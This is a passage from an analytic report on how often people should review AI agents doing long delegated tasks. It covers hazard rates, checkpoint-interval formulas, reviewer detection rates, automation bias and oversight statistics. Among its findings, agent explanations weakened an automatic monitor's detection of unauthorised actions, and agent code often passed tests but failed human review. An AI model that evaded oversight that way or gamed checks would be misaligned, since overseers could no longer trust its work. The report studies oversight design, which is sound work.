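In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The gap was 9 to 16 percentage points in all three experiments with this model, and 32 points in the fourth experiment, which used gpt-oss-20b and tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

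Most of Qwen3-8B's difficulty came from the longer lists. When Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only 24 steps, the model did almost as badly on those steps as when it had to do all 48. The longer lists accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's difficulty.

Risk also rose during the runs. If the hazard rate on a problem is constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, since both numbers come from the same runs.

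Restarting the task halfway removed the extra risk. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number after step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task. The failure rate in each block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about what it had been at the start of a short task.

These experiments used small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to an agent paying invoices. But the prefix assumption did fail, which made k look too large. In the first experiment, Zhao's method gave a k of about 7.4 from final results alone and 3.8 from progress within runs. The same kind of error may explain part of the apparent rise in hazard rates in METR's data.

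### After the first mistake

The hazard rate covers only the first serious error. Some evidence that seems to show risk rising during a task may instead describe what happens after that error.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, such as keeping account balances up to date. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve best fitted the decline in success as tasks got longer, as expected if each step had the same chance of failure. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then fell sharply. Yet accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Both results could be true if the chance of a first error is constant from step to step, but that error then causes others, as when an agent carries a wrong balance forward.

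The task most like an agent's work was following a hidden chain of links with a tool. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old, so today's agents would probably succeed on much longer chains.

Mittal's projections for longer work are also doubtful. At the average reliability of 61% per step, the chance of completing eight steps would be 2%, but Mittal projects 42%. Averaging over very reliable and very unreliable combinations of model and task might explain the higher figure, in which case mixed difficulty affects this projection too.

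Sinha and colleagues tested whether seeing earlier errors causes models to make new ones. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and made a chosen share of the earlier answers in the record wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and this was true of larger models too. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, deleting the history helped. Leading agents now reason before they act, so this effect probably matters less than it did.

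Errors still cluster in more realistic work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents using models such as Claude and GPT-5. Human annotators marked the first mistake. In programming tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

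Differences in task difficulty may account for part of that jump. Runs on tasks that are too hard for the agent contain many wrong steps, while runs on easy tasks contain few. If we pool these runs, wrong steps will tend to follow wrong steps even when no error causes another. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves.

After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in programming, where failing tests often exposed the error, and 19% in computer use, where the feedback was poorer. Payments are more like computer use, because nothing crashes when money goes to the wrong account. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. These failures built up gradually, so a model based on the first serious error doesn't describe them well.

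### Random errors and tasks beyond the agent

Suppose a review shows that the agent has botched a ten-hour stretch of payments. If errors are random and the half-life is 20 hours, a second attempt has the same 71% chance of success as the first, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 91%. Shorter intervals between reviews save work because the agent has less to redo after each failure.

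But the agent would have the same 71% success rate if it handled 71% of such stretches perfectly and could not do the others at all. Redoing a failed stretch would then be useless. Each new attempt would cost $60 in rework and $60 for the review, and a shorter interval would reduce this waste but the agent would still fail.

GPT-5's results are in between. If it succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, a second attempt at a failed task would succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 50% if failures were purely random.

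When most failures happen because some jobs are too hard for the agent, the owner gains more from learning early which jobs those are. The agent could start with one invoice of each unusual kind, such as one from a foreign supplier or one with a partial refund, and an accountant could check those before it continued. The owner could then give the kinds it got wrong to a bookkeeper.

A small test would help the owner find out whether the agent fails at random or finds some batches harder than others. In a trial of 30 four-hour batches, about four would fail. The agent could redo those four on a copy of the records, without sending any money or seeing the accountant's corrections. If errors are random, each batch has a 13% chance of failing again, so probably none or one of them will. If all four fail again, they are almost certainly harder for the agent than the rest. The extra reviews would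 cost $240.

The owner must also decide whether to restart the agent after each review or let it continue with everything it has read and written so far. If the hazard rate is highest just after a fresh start, every restart puts the agent back into its riskiest phase. If the rate rises as the agent works, restarting makes it safer. For a 40-hour job and a 50% horizon of 20 hours, the chance of getting through the whole job without a serious error would be:

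| Hazard rate during the work | No restart | Restart every 10 hours | Restart every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 35% | 16% | 1% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 6% | 50% | 93% |

These figures assume that a restart resets the risk completely and that each curve describes risk within a single job. Nobody has established either assumption for real agents. Whether risk rises or falls during a task still matters a great deal, because if Ord were right that it falls, an owner who restarted the agent every hour would almost guarantee an error. Zhao's restart experiment suggests the opposite. A changing hazard rate would also be a reason to space the reviews unevenly.

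A restart can still do harm if the agent loses information it needs. Zhao's model restarted from a correct intermediate result, but when Mittal shortened the history models could see, success fell faster as tasks got longer. A payments agent that restarts without a list of the invoices it has already paid may pay some of them twice. The best time for the owner to restart it is just after a review, when the accountant has checked that list and the suppliers' bank details.

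## Balancing the cost of checking against the work lost

A program that runs for days can crash, and if it has saved nothing, it has to start over. Long computations therefore pause at intervals to copy their working data to storage, and after a crash they continue from the latest copy. The computation makes no progress while it saves, but a crash long after the last save wastes a lot of work. The payments owner faces a similar choice, because each review costs $60 and the agent may have to redo any work it has done since the last review.

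### Young's rule

In the early 1970s, computer operators chose the interval by rules of thumb. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), replaced these with a short calculation. Suppose a check costs c, serious errors occur at a constant hazard rate λ, and each hour of lost work costs w. With a check after every T hours of work, checking costs c/T per hour. Errors occur λ times per hour on average. If the system notices an error immediately, it loses the work done since the last check, which is half an interval on average. The overhead per hour of work is therefore

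c/T + λwT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λw/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λw)).

At this interval, reviews and rework cost the same per human-hour. For the payments agent, the interval is √(2 × 60 / (0.0347 × 6)), or 24 human-hours, and reviews and rework each cost about $2.50 per human-hour.

Young measured both saves and lost work in machine time, so c was the time a save takes. At one IBM installation, jobs ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures and a save took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

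Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for complications that Young had left out, such as several failures in one interval and failures during a restart. If a save takes time δ and the mean time between failures is M (which equals 1/λ), the refined interval is

T = √(2δM) × [1 + ⅓√(δ/(2M)) + δ/(18M)] − δ

as long as δ is less than 2M. For slower saves, T is simply M. A computation that follows this formula takes at most 0.2% longer than it would with the best possible interval. The time needed to restart after a failure doesn't appear in the formula, because it lengthens the whole run by the same factor whatever the interval.

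The refinement matters when a save takes up a large share of the time between failures. Daly simulated a 500-hour computation with five-minute saves:

| Mean time between failures | Young's interval | Daly's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 6 hours | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |

The payments case is most like the last row. A $60 review costs as much as redoing ten human-hours of work, and the agent averages only 28.9 human-hours between serious errors. Daly's formula gives an interval of 17.8 human-hours, compared with Young's 24. Daly's formula fits this case only roughly, because it assumes failures can also happen during a save, whereas the agent makes no payments while the accountant reviews.

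### When only a check reveals the error

Young assumed that someone notices a failure at essentially the moment it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment until the review. If the accountant then can't tell where the trouble began, the agent has to redo the whole interval. Each error now costs wT, twice as much as before, and the overhead becomes

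c/T + λwT

which is lowest at T = √(c/(λw)), or 17 human-hours for the payments agent. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), derive the same rule for silent errors in computers. There, c covers both verifying the data and saving it, so the latest saved copy is always a good one.

Some errors in delegated work are noisy, as when a bank rejects a payment to a closed account. The survey also covers work with both noisy and silent errors. Each noisy error wastes half an interval of work and each silent error wastes a whole interval, so the best interval lies between those given by the two rules. If half of the payments agent's errors were noisy, the best interval would be 19.6 human-hours.

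These formulas still assume that errors are rare. With an interval of 17 human-hours, λT is 0.59, and the silent-error rule assumes that the agent redoes each interval 0.59 times on average. But redone work can also contain serious errors. Each pass through the interval is free of them with probability e^(−λT), so the agent needs e^(λT) passes on average to get a clean one, which here is 1.80 passes, or 0.80 repeats. The approximation also leaves out the additional $60 review that each repeat requires. These omissions matter little when λT is small, but here they make long intervals look considerably cheaper than they are.

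Including every repeat and every review, the cost per hour of accepted work is

(wT + c) × e^(λT) / T

The logarithm of this cost is lowest where λ = c/(T(wT + c)), which rearranges to

T² + (c/w)T − c/(λw) = 0.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this condition for AI agents built on language models, measuring work in steps and costs in calls to the model. In the payments case c/w is 10 and c/(λw) is 288.5, so the best interval is

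T = (−10 + √(100 + 4 × 288.5)) / 2 = 12.7 human-hours.

Without the middle term, (c/w)T, the condition would reduce to the silent-error rule. That term is negligible for a computer that saves in seconds and runs for an hour between saves, but not for the owner, because the review costs as much as ten human-hours of rework.

For a 40-hour job split into equal intervals, and counting the first pass at the same $6 an hour as rework, the expected costs are:

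| Intervals in the job | Length (human-hours) | Average passes per interval | Cost of all work and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.00 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.00 | $720 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 1.59 | $667 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.41 | $679 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.19 | $856 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.04 | $2,733 |

With a single $60 review at the end, the work has only a 25% chance of passing, so the agent would do the whole job four times on average and the owner would pay for four reviews. Dividing the job into three intervals costs the least, though a fourth adds only $12.

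### How much precision the interval needs

In Young's formula, an interval r times as long as the best one multiplies the overhead by (r + 1/r)/2. An interval twice or half the best length therefore raises the overhead by only a quarter, and one three times or a third the best length raises it by two thirds.

The exact cost curve for the payments agent is nearly as flat, but less symmetrical. The overhead, which is added to the basic $6 per human-hour, is lowest at an interval of 12.7 human-hours, where it is $10.65 per human-hour. Halving that interval raises the overhead by 24%, and doubling it raises the overhead by 33%, because long intervals need more repeats. The silent-error rule's interval of 17 human-hours has only 5% more overhead than the best interval. Young's formula gives 24 human-hours, which has 27% more overhead. The formula also predicts an overhead of $5 per human-hour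 at that interval, when the true figure is $13.54.

This flatness makes the uncertainty from a small trial matter less. A trial of thirty batches of payments narrowed the half-life only to between eight and 51 human-hours, so the best interval could be anywhere from 6.9 to 22.6. If the owner plans with a half-life of 20 and the true half-life is anywhere between eight and 51, the overhead is at most 27% above the minimum. This limit covers only the overhead from reviews and rework.

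The square root also limits how much a better agent lengthens the interval. Under either simple rule, halving the error rate makes the interval 1.4 times as long, and doubling the interval requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. In the payments case, the exact condition gives a slightly larger increase when the error rate halves, from 12.7 to 19.5 human-hours. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons grow tenfold in a year. If an agent's error rate on payments fell tenfold over the same period, which is far from certain, the interval would be only 3.2 times as long under the simple rules.

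### The rule in large computing systems

Training a large AI model requires hundreds or thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to work in step, so one faulty chip can stop the whole run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model with 102 billion parameters on 504 GPUs. Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56.2 hours on average.

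For most of that time a save took about 18 seconds, for which Young's formula gives an interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times as long. By Lablup's calculation, saving and lost work together took up 2.2% of training time at that interval. The minimum under the formula is about 1.3%, so the longer interval wasted less than one additional percentage point of training time. In a later phase the team saved every 81.5 minutes, when the best interval was 58 minutes, and the time taken up by saving and lost work was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

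Those percentages come from the model, but the measured losses were similar. The 23 failures lost 22.6 hours of training, or 1.7% of the total. The average loss was 0.98 hours, a little under half the usual interval. Individual losses were less evenly spread than the theory assumes, because operators sometimes stopped a run just after a save. Other failures erased two or three hours of work.

Restarting took another 33 minutes on average. *SPARe* (2026) describes a different formula for systems where restarts waste more time than lost work does. With Lablup's figures, that formula gives 45.5 minutes instead of 45, so the choice of formula hardly matters at this scale.

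Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. If a save still took 18 seconds, Young's interval would be just under 11 minutes. Failures were 18 times as frequent as on Lablup's cluster, but saves would be only about four times as frequent.

Few of the known failures in training are silent. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed six interruptions in those 54 days on silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without raising an alarm. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed, but crashes are clearly the main problem. Silent errors probably make up a much larger share of failures in payments and other office work, so the shorter intervals are more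 relevant there.

Real machines also don't have a constant hazard rate. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that curves with a falling hazard rate fit processor failures better, and that all nine systems in one study had periods of frequent failures. They still judge the rule good enough in many of these settings. Some systems switch to a shorter interval when failures are frequent. Young had noticed the clustering in 1974 and attributed it to failed repairs: "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't".

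### From machines to delegated work

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, which had to carry a number through 16 steps of multiplication and addition. It made an error in about 4.9% of steps. After every few steps, a program checked the result and, if it was wrong, sent the model back to the last accepted number. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Using error rates from separate problems, they correctly predicted that, of the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would require the fewest calls in total.

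The third match was partly luck, because at that price the formula's costs for checking every 8 steps and every 16 steps are within half a percent of each other. But the predicted costs were also close to the measured ones. At a price of 1, with a check every four steps, the formula predicted 24.4 model calls per problem, and the measured cost was 24.2. The predictions were accurate even though the error rate varied sharply between points in the calculation. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the check is perfect and the hazard rate always stays between two limits, the expected cost stays between the costs for those limits.

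That condition was easy to meet in the experiment because the checking program could calculate the right answer directly. Few principals can check work this way, and most delegated work differs from a computation in other ways too.

#### Saving and judging are separate jobs

A computer save takes seconds in training, but it records the current state without checking whether it is correct. An accountant's review is expensive because the accountant has to judge whether the work is right.

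The owner can therefore make copies much more often than the accountant reviews. Suppose the system copies the supplier list and payment log every human-hour. If a review finds an error and the accountant can work out which copy was the last good one, the agent only has to redo the work after that copy. If errors are rare, that work averages about half the interval between reviews, as Young assumed, instead of the whole interval.

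For this to work, the company has to keep the older copies. When errors take longer to surface than the time between saves, *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay. Aupy and colleagues find that Young's formula remains a good approximation as long as the delay is short compared with the time between errors. The findings probably differ because Aupy and colleagues let the computation go back past the latest copy to an earlier, clean one.

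Sometimes an error requires redoing even less than half an interval of work. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes computing systems that track which tasks depend on a failed one and redo only those. It describes whether the Young and Daly formulas remain accurate for such systems as an open question. Payments are similar, because a wrong account number affects only one supplier's payments in the batch. If repairing an error meant redoing a tenth of the interval, the silent-error rule would give an interval of about 54 human-hours, longer than the whole job. The accountant would still have to find every affected payment.

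#### A second attempt may repeat the first mistake

The rules assume that redone work is as likely to succeed as new work, which is often untrue even of hardware. Lablup's system automatically restarted failed training runs. It made 73 attempts across 12 such episodes, but training resumed in only four of the 12. Some faults were still present when the run restarted.

AI agents repeat their failures too. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) used records of a coding agent's repeated attempts at 500 software tasks to calculate how many it would complete if it started afresh after each failure. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks, and up to four attempts completed 70.0%. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have completed 97%.

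Each further attempt also made the extra successes more expensive. A completed task cost $0.70 on average with one attempt, but each additional task completed by a second attempt cost about $3, by a third about $7, and by a fourth about $10. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the cost would have stayed at $0.70. It rose because the agent completes the easier tasks first, so the tasks left for another attempt are increasingly ones it can't do.

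Telling an agent what went wrong may help more than having it start afresh. In *FIRE* (2026), agents given guidance based on earlier failures passed 17 of 28 attempts, compared with 11 for agents without it. Agents that had to verify their work every time, but got no guidance, also passed 11. The sample is small, and plausible effects range from modest to very large. Still, an accountant who finds a wrong payment should probably tell the agent what was wrong before it tries again.

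If the agent keeps failing and a person has to take over, w is no longer $6. If a bookkeeper redoes each failed interval at $40 an hour, the best interval for the payments job falls to about seven human-hours. An owner who relies on a bookkeeper to redo failed work but uses the agent's low cost in the formula will review too rarely.

#### Reviewers cost far more than agents

On Lablup's cluster, a save was equivalent to losing 18 seconds of work. In the payments case, a review is equivalent to losing ten human-hours of work. Reviews can be even more expensive relative to the work they check. The first attempt by Huang's coding agent cost about 42 cents per task, so the price of a $60 review would cover more than 140 attempts.

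When agents are this cheap, the simple rules give extremely long intervals. If redoing a human-hour of payments cost 60 cents instead of $6, the silent-error rule would give 54 human-hours, and the interval would grow without limit as that cost approached zero. The exact condition gives 23.4 human-hours at 60 cents and never exceeds 1/λ, or 28.9, because a failed interval needs another review even if the rework is free. Daly's formula has the same upper limit when saves are very slow. At 28.9 human-hours, the accountant would reject 63% of the intervals, and the owner would save money only because the agent's wasted work cost little.

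The result also depends on the review costing $60 however much work it covers, but an accountant who examines every invoice takes longer over a larger batch. Zhao and colleagues show that if the cost of a check is purely proportional to the work it covers, the cheapest policy is to check every step, because checking less often saves nothing on reviews and means redoing more work after an error.

Most reviews probably have a fixed cost and a cost proportional to the amount of work reviewed. The accountant has to open the files and recall the company's rules before looking at any invoice. Suppose this preparation costs $20, and examining each human-hour of work costs another $4. A review of ten human-hours still costs $60, but the best interval falls from 12.7 to 6.7 human-hours. The owner should therefore find out how the reviewer's time divides between preparation and inspection, which the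 total bill for a typical review doesn't show.

A quick check of each step can also reduce how often full checks are needed, even if it misses some errors. In one of Zhao and colleagues' worked examples, the agent makes an error in 5% of steps. With full checks alone, the best interval between them is about five steps. Adding a quick check of every step, at a tenth of the cost of a full check, lengthens that interval to 51 steps and lowers the total cost by 22%. The example assumes that the quick check catches 99% of errors, which is a demanding assumption for a check that costs so little.

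All of these intervals were calculated assuming that redone work is the only loss from an error. With a check every 12.7 human-hours, about $25,400 is at risk just before each review, more than two and a half times what the owner can bear to lose. That interval would suit a job such as drafting the payments for someone to release later, where the agent can redo a bad batch before any money moves.

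## Checks that miss errors

The intervals calculated so far assume that a full review finds every serious error in the work it covers, but reviewers miss some. The *detection rate*, written q, is the probability that a check catches a given error. If the accountant who reviews the payments agent has a detection rate of 0.7, each review misses three errors in ten on average, and the agent keeps working with those mistakes in place.

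### How long an error survives

Suppose the accountant reviews the work every T human-hours. As in Young's rule, the agent does T/2 human-hours of work on average between an error and the next review. If that review misses the error, the agent does another T human-hours before the accountant looks again. When every review has the same chance q of catching the error, it takes 1/q reviews on average, so the error survives for 1/q − 1 full intervals after the first review. The average amount of work done with the error in place is therefore

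T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

An error goes uncaught for an average of half a review interval if reviews are perfect, 0.93 intervals if each review has a 70% chance of catching it, and 1.5 intervals if the chance is 50%. A later review can catch an old error only if the accountant rechecks earlier work or can still see the error's effects. A wrong account number stays in the supplier list, but a single wrong payment from last week is easy to miss.

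Now suppose each error causes damage d per human-hour until someone catches it. If errors arise at the rate λ and a review costs c, reviews and damage together cost

c/T + λdT(1/q − 1/2)

per human-hour. This is lowest at

T = √(2c/(λd)) × √(q/(2 − q)).

The first factor is the square-root rule from checkpointing, with damage in place of lost work. The second factor equals 1 for a perfect reviewer and shrinks as q falls.

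For the payments agent, suppose that a wrong account number diverts $100 per human-hour, a twentieth of the payments the agent makes in that time. The best intervals are then:

| Detection rate | Best interval (human-hours) | Reviews and damage per 40 human-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9 | $816 |
| 90% | 5.3 | $902 |
| 70% | 4.3 | $1,112 |
| 50% | 3.4 | $1,413 |
| 13.6% | 1.6 | $3,020 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked a dangerous command.

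Reliability engineers have a similar problem with equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator. In the standard model, from Barlow and Proschan's *Mathematical Theory of Reliability* (1965), each inspection costs c, each hour of undiscovered failure costs d, and inspections stop once one of them reveals the failure. With a constant hazard rate, the cheapest interval satisfies

e^(λT) − λT = 1 + λc/d.

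When λT is small, the left side is about 1 + (λT)²/2, and the condition reduces to T = √(2c/(λd)), which is the formula above with q = 1. For the payments agent, the exact condition gives 5.7 human-hours instead of the formula's 5.9. The basic model assumes that inspections never miss a failure, so it needs the same kind of correction for q.

### Catching an error in time

An average can hide a few errors that survive for a long time. The owner can bear a loss of $10,000, and each human-hour of work exposes $2,000, so the owner might instead want 95% confidence that someone catches an error before the agent has done five more human-hours of work.

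The chance that k independent reviews all miss an error is (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.7, it is 30% for one review, 9% for two and 2.7% for three, so the owner needs three. The worst moment for an error is just after a review, when the third review is still 3T human-hours away. Fitting three reviews into five human-hours gives

T = 5/3 = 1.7 human-hours.

That is 24 reviews over the job, costing $1,440. A perfect reviewer would need only eight, costing $480. The owner could lengthen the interval to 1.9 human-hours by accepting 95% as an average over all errors, including those that arise shortly before a review.

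Improving the reviews may cost less than adding more of them. If the accountant caught 78% of errors instead of 70%, 16 reviews over the job would be enough, or two in every five human-hours. The owner could then pay up to $90 per review without spending more than before. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of errors would have to check the work every 14 minutes. Those 168 reviews would cost $10,080, slightly more than the loss they were supposed to prevent.

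### When reviews miss the same errors

Repeated reviews often miss the same errors, but the analysis so far assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching an error. Suppose the accountant compares every payment with the supplier list, and 30% of serious errors are in the list itself. The accountant catches all the other errors, so q is still 0.7, but three reviews catch no more errors than one.

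In a milder, more realistic version, the accountant has a 90% chance in each review of catching each of three quarters of the errors, and a 10% chance of catching each of the rest. The average is again 70%, but three reviews catch only 82% of errors instead of 97%. Reaching 95% within five human-hours would take 16 reviews, or one every 19 minutes. The average number of reviews needed to catch an error rises from 1.4 to 3.3 because some errors survive many reviews. The cheapest interval in the $100-an-hour example falls from 4.3 to 2.5 human-hours.

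In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had students look for planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average. If their misses had been independent, three people would have found 95% between them, but the groups found 83%.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands allows a similar comparison between people and software. Its automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked 143. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. So the testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

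One remedy is to use reviewers who differ from each other and from the agent. Snorkel (2026) runs Senior SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks with a stricter standard than passing tests. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met that standard on 33 tasks, or 34.7%. All three succeeded on 13 tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55. If their successes had been independent, all three would have succeeded on about four tasks and at least one on about 69. I expect a similar pattern in reviewing, although it is a different task from solving. A different model would miss many of the errors the agent misses, but would catch some of them.

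What a reviewer reads also affects how well it catches errors. Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the check worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised. Similarly, an accountant could look at the invoices and payments before reading the agent's summary.

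The owner can't learn q from ordinary reviews, since nobody records an error that everyone missed. The owner could estimate it by planting a few known errors in a copy of the records and having the accountant review it. Having the accountant review the same copy again a week later would show whether they find errors they missed the first time.

### How well people review

Even attentive people miss more rare events the longer they watch for them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each later half hour.

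Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the payments case, an interval of ten human-hours has a 29% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 6% for an interval of 1.7 human-hours. More frequent reviews or a better agent therefore leave the accountant with less to find in each review.

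People also look less carefully when they expect a machine to warn them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that flagged most of the important events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

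These were laboratory tasks, mostly visual ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about accountants. The data on permission requests come from people supervising real agents. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to the one from August 2026. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. The rates for requests and plans aren't directly comparable, though, since a user may reject a plan out of preference, without finding an error in it.

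Many users had stopped the approval requests. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that in practice allowed the agent to run nearly any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So at least some experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

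Some work gets no human review. Amplifying (2026) examined 268 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that established GitHub projects accepted in the summer of 2026. It found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and someone may have read the code without leaving a public record.

### When more checks catch fewer errors

The formulas above treat q as fixed, however often the accountant has to review. Suppose instead that the accountant catches 70% of errors when reviewing once every five human-hours, and that each additional review in that time lowers the rate by ten percentage points. The chance of catching an error within five human-hours is then:

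| Reviews per five human-hours | Detection rate per review | Chance of catching the error | Cost of reviews for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | $480 |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | $960 |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | $1,440 |
| 4 | 40% | 87% | $1,920 |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | $2,400 |
| 6 | 20% | 74% | $2,880 |

After three reviews, the owner pays more to catch fewer errors. This accountant would never reach 95%, however many reviews they did, so the owner would have to bring in a second reviewer or improve the reviews.

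The decline in this example is invented. When q is small, k reviews catch roughly 1 − e^(−kq) of the errors, so adding reviews helps only if kq rises. If doubling the number of reviews halves the detection rate, the extra reviews catch no more errors. In Anthropic's test, the rate fell by more than two thirds over a long session. Part of that drop could be a selection effect, if the testers who got through many requests were the ones who approved them quickly.

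A reviewer's workload also depends on how many agents they supervise. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI. The agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day reviewing would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. In mid-August, when OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, the same researcher would have had almost ten minutes.

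Those minutes may be less scarce than they look, because the count of simultaneous agents includes subagents, which other agents start, and a researcher may need to read only their combined result. But agents still need help with long tasks. In the first report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human-hours involved at least one human intervention. Running many agents at once is also less common elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that just over 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

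OpenAI published a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and some errors came to light only after release. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

### What automatic checks miss

Software doesn't get tired, and auto mode's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Running it also costs far less than a person's time. But an automatic check can find only the kinds of errors it was built to find.

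METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR tested one model on 18 large programming tasks, and its own staff reviewed the code. The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covered five models and 95 smaller tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed the code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

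The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The share of all tasks that counted as solved was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic testing. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

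These results give a rough detection rate for the tests. Of 475 AI-written changes, 210 failed the tests. Another 166, or about 115 after the adjustment, passed but did not satisfy the maintainers. If every change that failed was unacceptable, the tests caught between 56% and 65% of the unacceptable work. That rate is lower than the accountant's 70%, but a test costs almost nothing to run.

The difference is larger when measured as a time horizon. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* gives about 50 minutes under automatic grading and about eight under maintainer review, but notes that these estimates are less stable than the success rates. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study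 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's agents may do better.

Reviewers also reject good work, as the maintainers' 68% shows. If an accountant wrongly rejected 5% of clean batches, 24 reviews would produce about one false alarm per job, and eight reviews would produce about one every two or three jobs. Each false alarm leads to rework and another review, which is a further reason to avoid very short intervals.

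#### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also do some of the checking itself. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, a November 2026 cohort study, linked more self-checking to fewer mistakes (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98). In the study, 106 agents built on nine models did the same 20 data-analysis tasks, and the answer was wrong or missing in 30% of the 2,120 completed tasks. Starting from a 30% error rate, the odds ratio would correspond to a rate of about 26%.

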